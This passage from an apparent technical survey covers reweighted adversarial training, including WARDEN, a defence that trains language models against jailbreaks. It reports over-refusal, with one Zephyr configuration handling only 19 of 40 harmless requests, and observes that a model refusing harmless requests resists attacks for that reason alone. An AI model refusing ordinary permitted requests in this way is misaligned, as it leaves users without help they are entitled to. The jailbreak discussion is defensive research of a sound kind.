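3. Update the model on the weighted loss.

The second part depends on the batch size, not the network, so it added less than 6% to the training time of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But training a tiny network on MNIST took more than four times as long.

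Bennouna and colleagues compared HR training with ERM and PGD training on CIFAR-10, choosing each method's settings on held-out data. In some tests they kept only a quarter of the training images or gave 10% of them wrong labels. The attack had a Euclidean limit of 0.1, a fifth of the usual size. The average error rates were:

| Training data | Attack at test time | ERM | PGD | HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
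| Complete | no | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Complete | yes | 35.4% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| A quarter, some wrong labels | no | 28.8% | 30.1% | 25.3% |
| A quarter | yes | 43.9% | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| A quarter, some wrong labels | yes | 52.2% | 40.6% | 36.6% |

HR training was the best of the three in every row. This is partly to be expected, since the other two methods are special cases of HR training and tuning on the held-out data could have selected either of them. The largest gain over PGD training came with wrong labels, which PGD training isn't designed to handle.

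In the 200-epoch experiment on robust overfitting, HR training with α = 0 ended at an error of 49.6%, only 1.8 points above its lowest, while PGD training ended at 53.9%. PGD training with early stopping, an older and simpler remedy, did better than both, at 46.9%. Bennouna and colleagues argue that PGD's test error changes steeply around its lowest point, which could make early stopping unreliable on smaller data sets.

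### Reweighting on top of a transport ball

Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed region of HR training with a Wasserstein ball. Their adversary first moves the data within radius ε, then reweights within a KL budget, again with the arguments swapped. The exact dual has three extra variables and a hard search at each data point, so they approximate it. They find attacked images with Bui and colleagues' method, then choose weights p_i for the batch to maximise the average loss subject to

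Σ (1/n)·log( (1/n)/p_i ) ≤ r.

The adversary's best weights are proportional to 1/(ν − ℓ_i), where ν is above the highest loss and is chosen so that the adversary uses the whole budget. For losses of 1, 2 and 3 and the default r = 0.1, the weights are 18%, 28% and 54%. Exponential weights with a KL divergence of 0.1 would be 17%, 30% and 53%, so the direction of the divergence hardly matters with a budget this small.

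The table gives average results over three runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Best" and "final" are accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Best | Final | Final, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| Distributional PGD | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| HR | 84.0% | 51.2% | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% | 44.1% |

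The new method lost 3.4 points after its peak, compared with 7.8 for PGD training, and had the best final accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it lost 5.9 points instead of 7.5. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, where the new method's final accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 48.8% for PGD training.

However, the drop is smaller partly because the new method has a lower peak. Stopping PGD training at the right moment would give 52.9% robust accuracy, which is more than the new method reaches at any point. The experiments suggest that reweighting makes long training safer, but not that it produces a more robust network than early stopping does. A larger budget also lowers clean accuracy, which fell to 80.4% at r = 0.2.

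### Language models that refuse harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people can sometimes get around this with prompts known as jailbreaks. One defence, continuous adversarial training, shifts the embedding of a harmful prompt, within a fixed limit, to make a harmful answer more likely, and then teaches the model to prefer a safe answer anyway. Shifting embeddings takes much less computation than searching over actual words.

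Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, added reweighting to this defence in May 2026 and named the method WARDEN. It perturbs each prompt separately and then reweights the resulting losses ℓ_i. No budget for movement passes between prompts, so there is no transport ball. The training objective is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + (λ + κ)·log( average of exp(ℓ_i/(λ + κ)) ) },

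where ρ limits the KL divergence and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The multiplier λ is a price for reweighting only. One version of WARDEN learns λ along with the model, and the other recalculates the best λ for every batch.

Zhang and colleagues applied WARDEN to three existing methods, called CAT, CAPO and MixAT, on four small open models from 2023 and 2024. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer, on 40 harmful requests. The figure averages direct requests, jailbreaks written by people and two automated attacks. A second test counted how many of 40 simple, harmless requests the model still handled properly. Some of the results were:

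| Model and base method | λ | Attack success | Harmless requests handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | recalculated | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | recalculated | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | recalculated | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | learned | 1.3% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
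| Llama-3-8B, CAT | recalculated | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

Mistral with CAPO gave the strongest result, because attack success fell by more than half and the model kept answering harmless requests. On Zephyr with CAPO, attack success also fell by almost half, but the number of harmless requests handled properly dropped from 39 to 19. A model that refuses half of all harmless requests will resist many attacks for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal on Llama-3 as the main exception to their results, although the loss on Zephyr was larger. Each test has 40 requests, so one request changes a score by 2.5 percentage points, and the smaller changes in the table could be chance.

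The attack success rate depended heavily on the strength of the reweighting. On Mistral with CAPO, it was 20.6% when λ was recalculated, 36.9% when λ was learned, and 53.6% when λ was fixed at 5, which was worse than CAPO without reweighting. The rate was lowest at a KL radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger radii, perhaps because a few very hard examples dominated the training. Reweighting also can't supply attacks that the base method never generates, so the model may still fail against an attack very different from those it was trained on.

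### Preferences that shift

Reweighting and movement also appear in training on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the answer that people preferred relative to the other one, measured against a reference copy of the model. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is

m = β·[ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ].

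Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model and the reference copy give to an answer, y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, and β is a scaling constant.

A model's users may have different preferences from the people who supplied the data. In 2025, Xu and co-authors (not the group behind FlowDRO) therefore trained against the worst distribution of preferences in a ball around the data. They proposed a Wasserstein version, WDPO, and a KL version, KLDPO. Sahu and Wells (2026) say in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that both have scalable training algorithms.

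The KL version should be easier to run. When Sahu and Wells built both kinds of set into another preference-training method, the Wasserstein set led to a penalty on the loss's gradient, and the KL set led to weights on the examples. The weights need only the losses that training already computes, whereas the gradient penalty needs extra differentiation and the Wasserstein set also needs a distance between texts. This does not establish that the KL version gives better models.

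Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, tested the Wasserstein version but not the KL one. They trained two small models on preferences about the emotions in short texts, then changed the mix of topics, the wording of the prompts and the preferences themselves. The table shows how often the model favoured the preferred answer:

| Model | Test data | DPO | WDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | unchanged | 86.9% | 84.9% |
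| Qwen2.5-0.5B | all three changes | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | unchanged | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | all three changes | 87.4% | 86.7% |

On the Qwen model, WDPO lost accuracy relative to DPO on familiar data but gained some under shift, as expected of a robust method. On the LLaMA model, it was less accurate than DPO in both cases.

Jian and Yang's own method, TPO, gives the adversary separate budgets for reweighting groups of examples, moving prompt embeddings at a squared Euclidean cost, and flipping a share s of the preference labels. Flipping a label raises the DPO loss by exactly the margin m, so when the margin is positive, flipping a share s adds s·m to the loss. The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, but with s = 0.05 the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, which discourages overconfidence in any one comparison.

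On the Qwen model, TPO scored 85.3% with all three changes, ahead of WDPO. On unchanged data it scored 87.0%, about the same as DPO. In theory, prompts in the same group share a transport budget. But the training algorithm fixes the transport penalty γ and limits how far each prompt can move, so one prompt cannot use budget left over from another.
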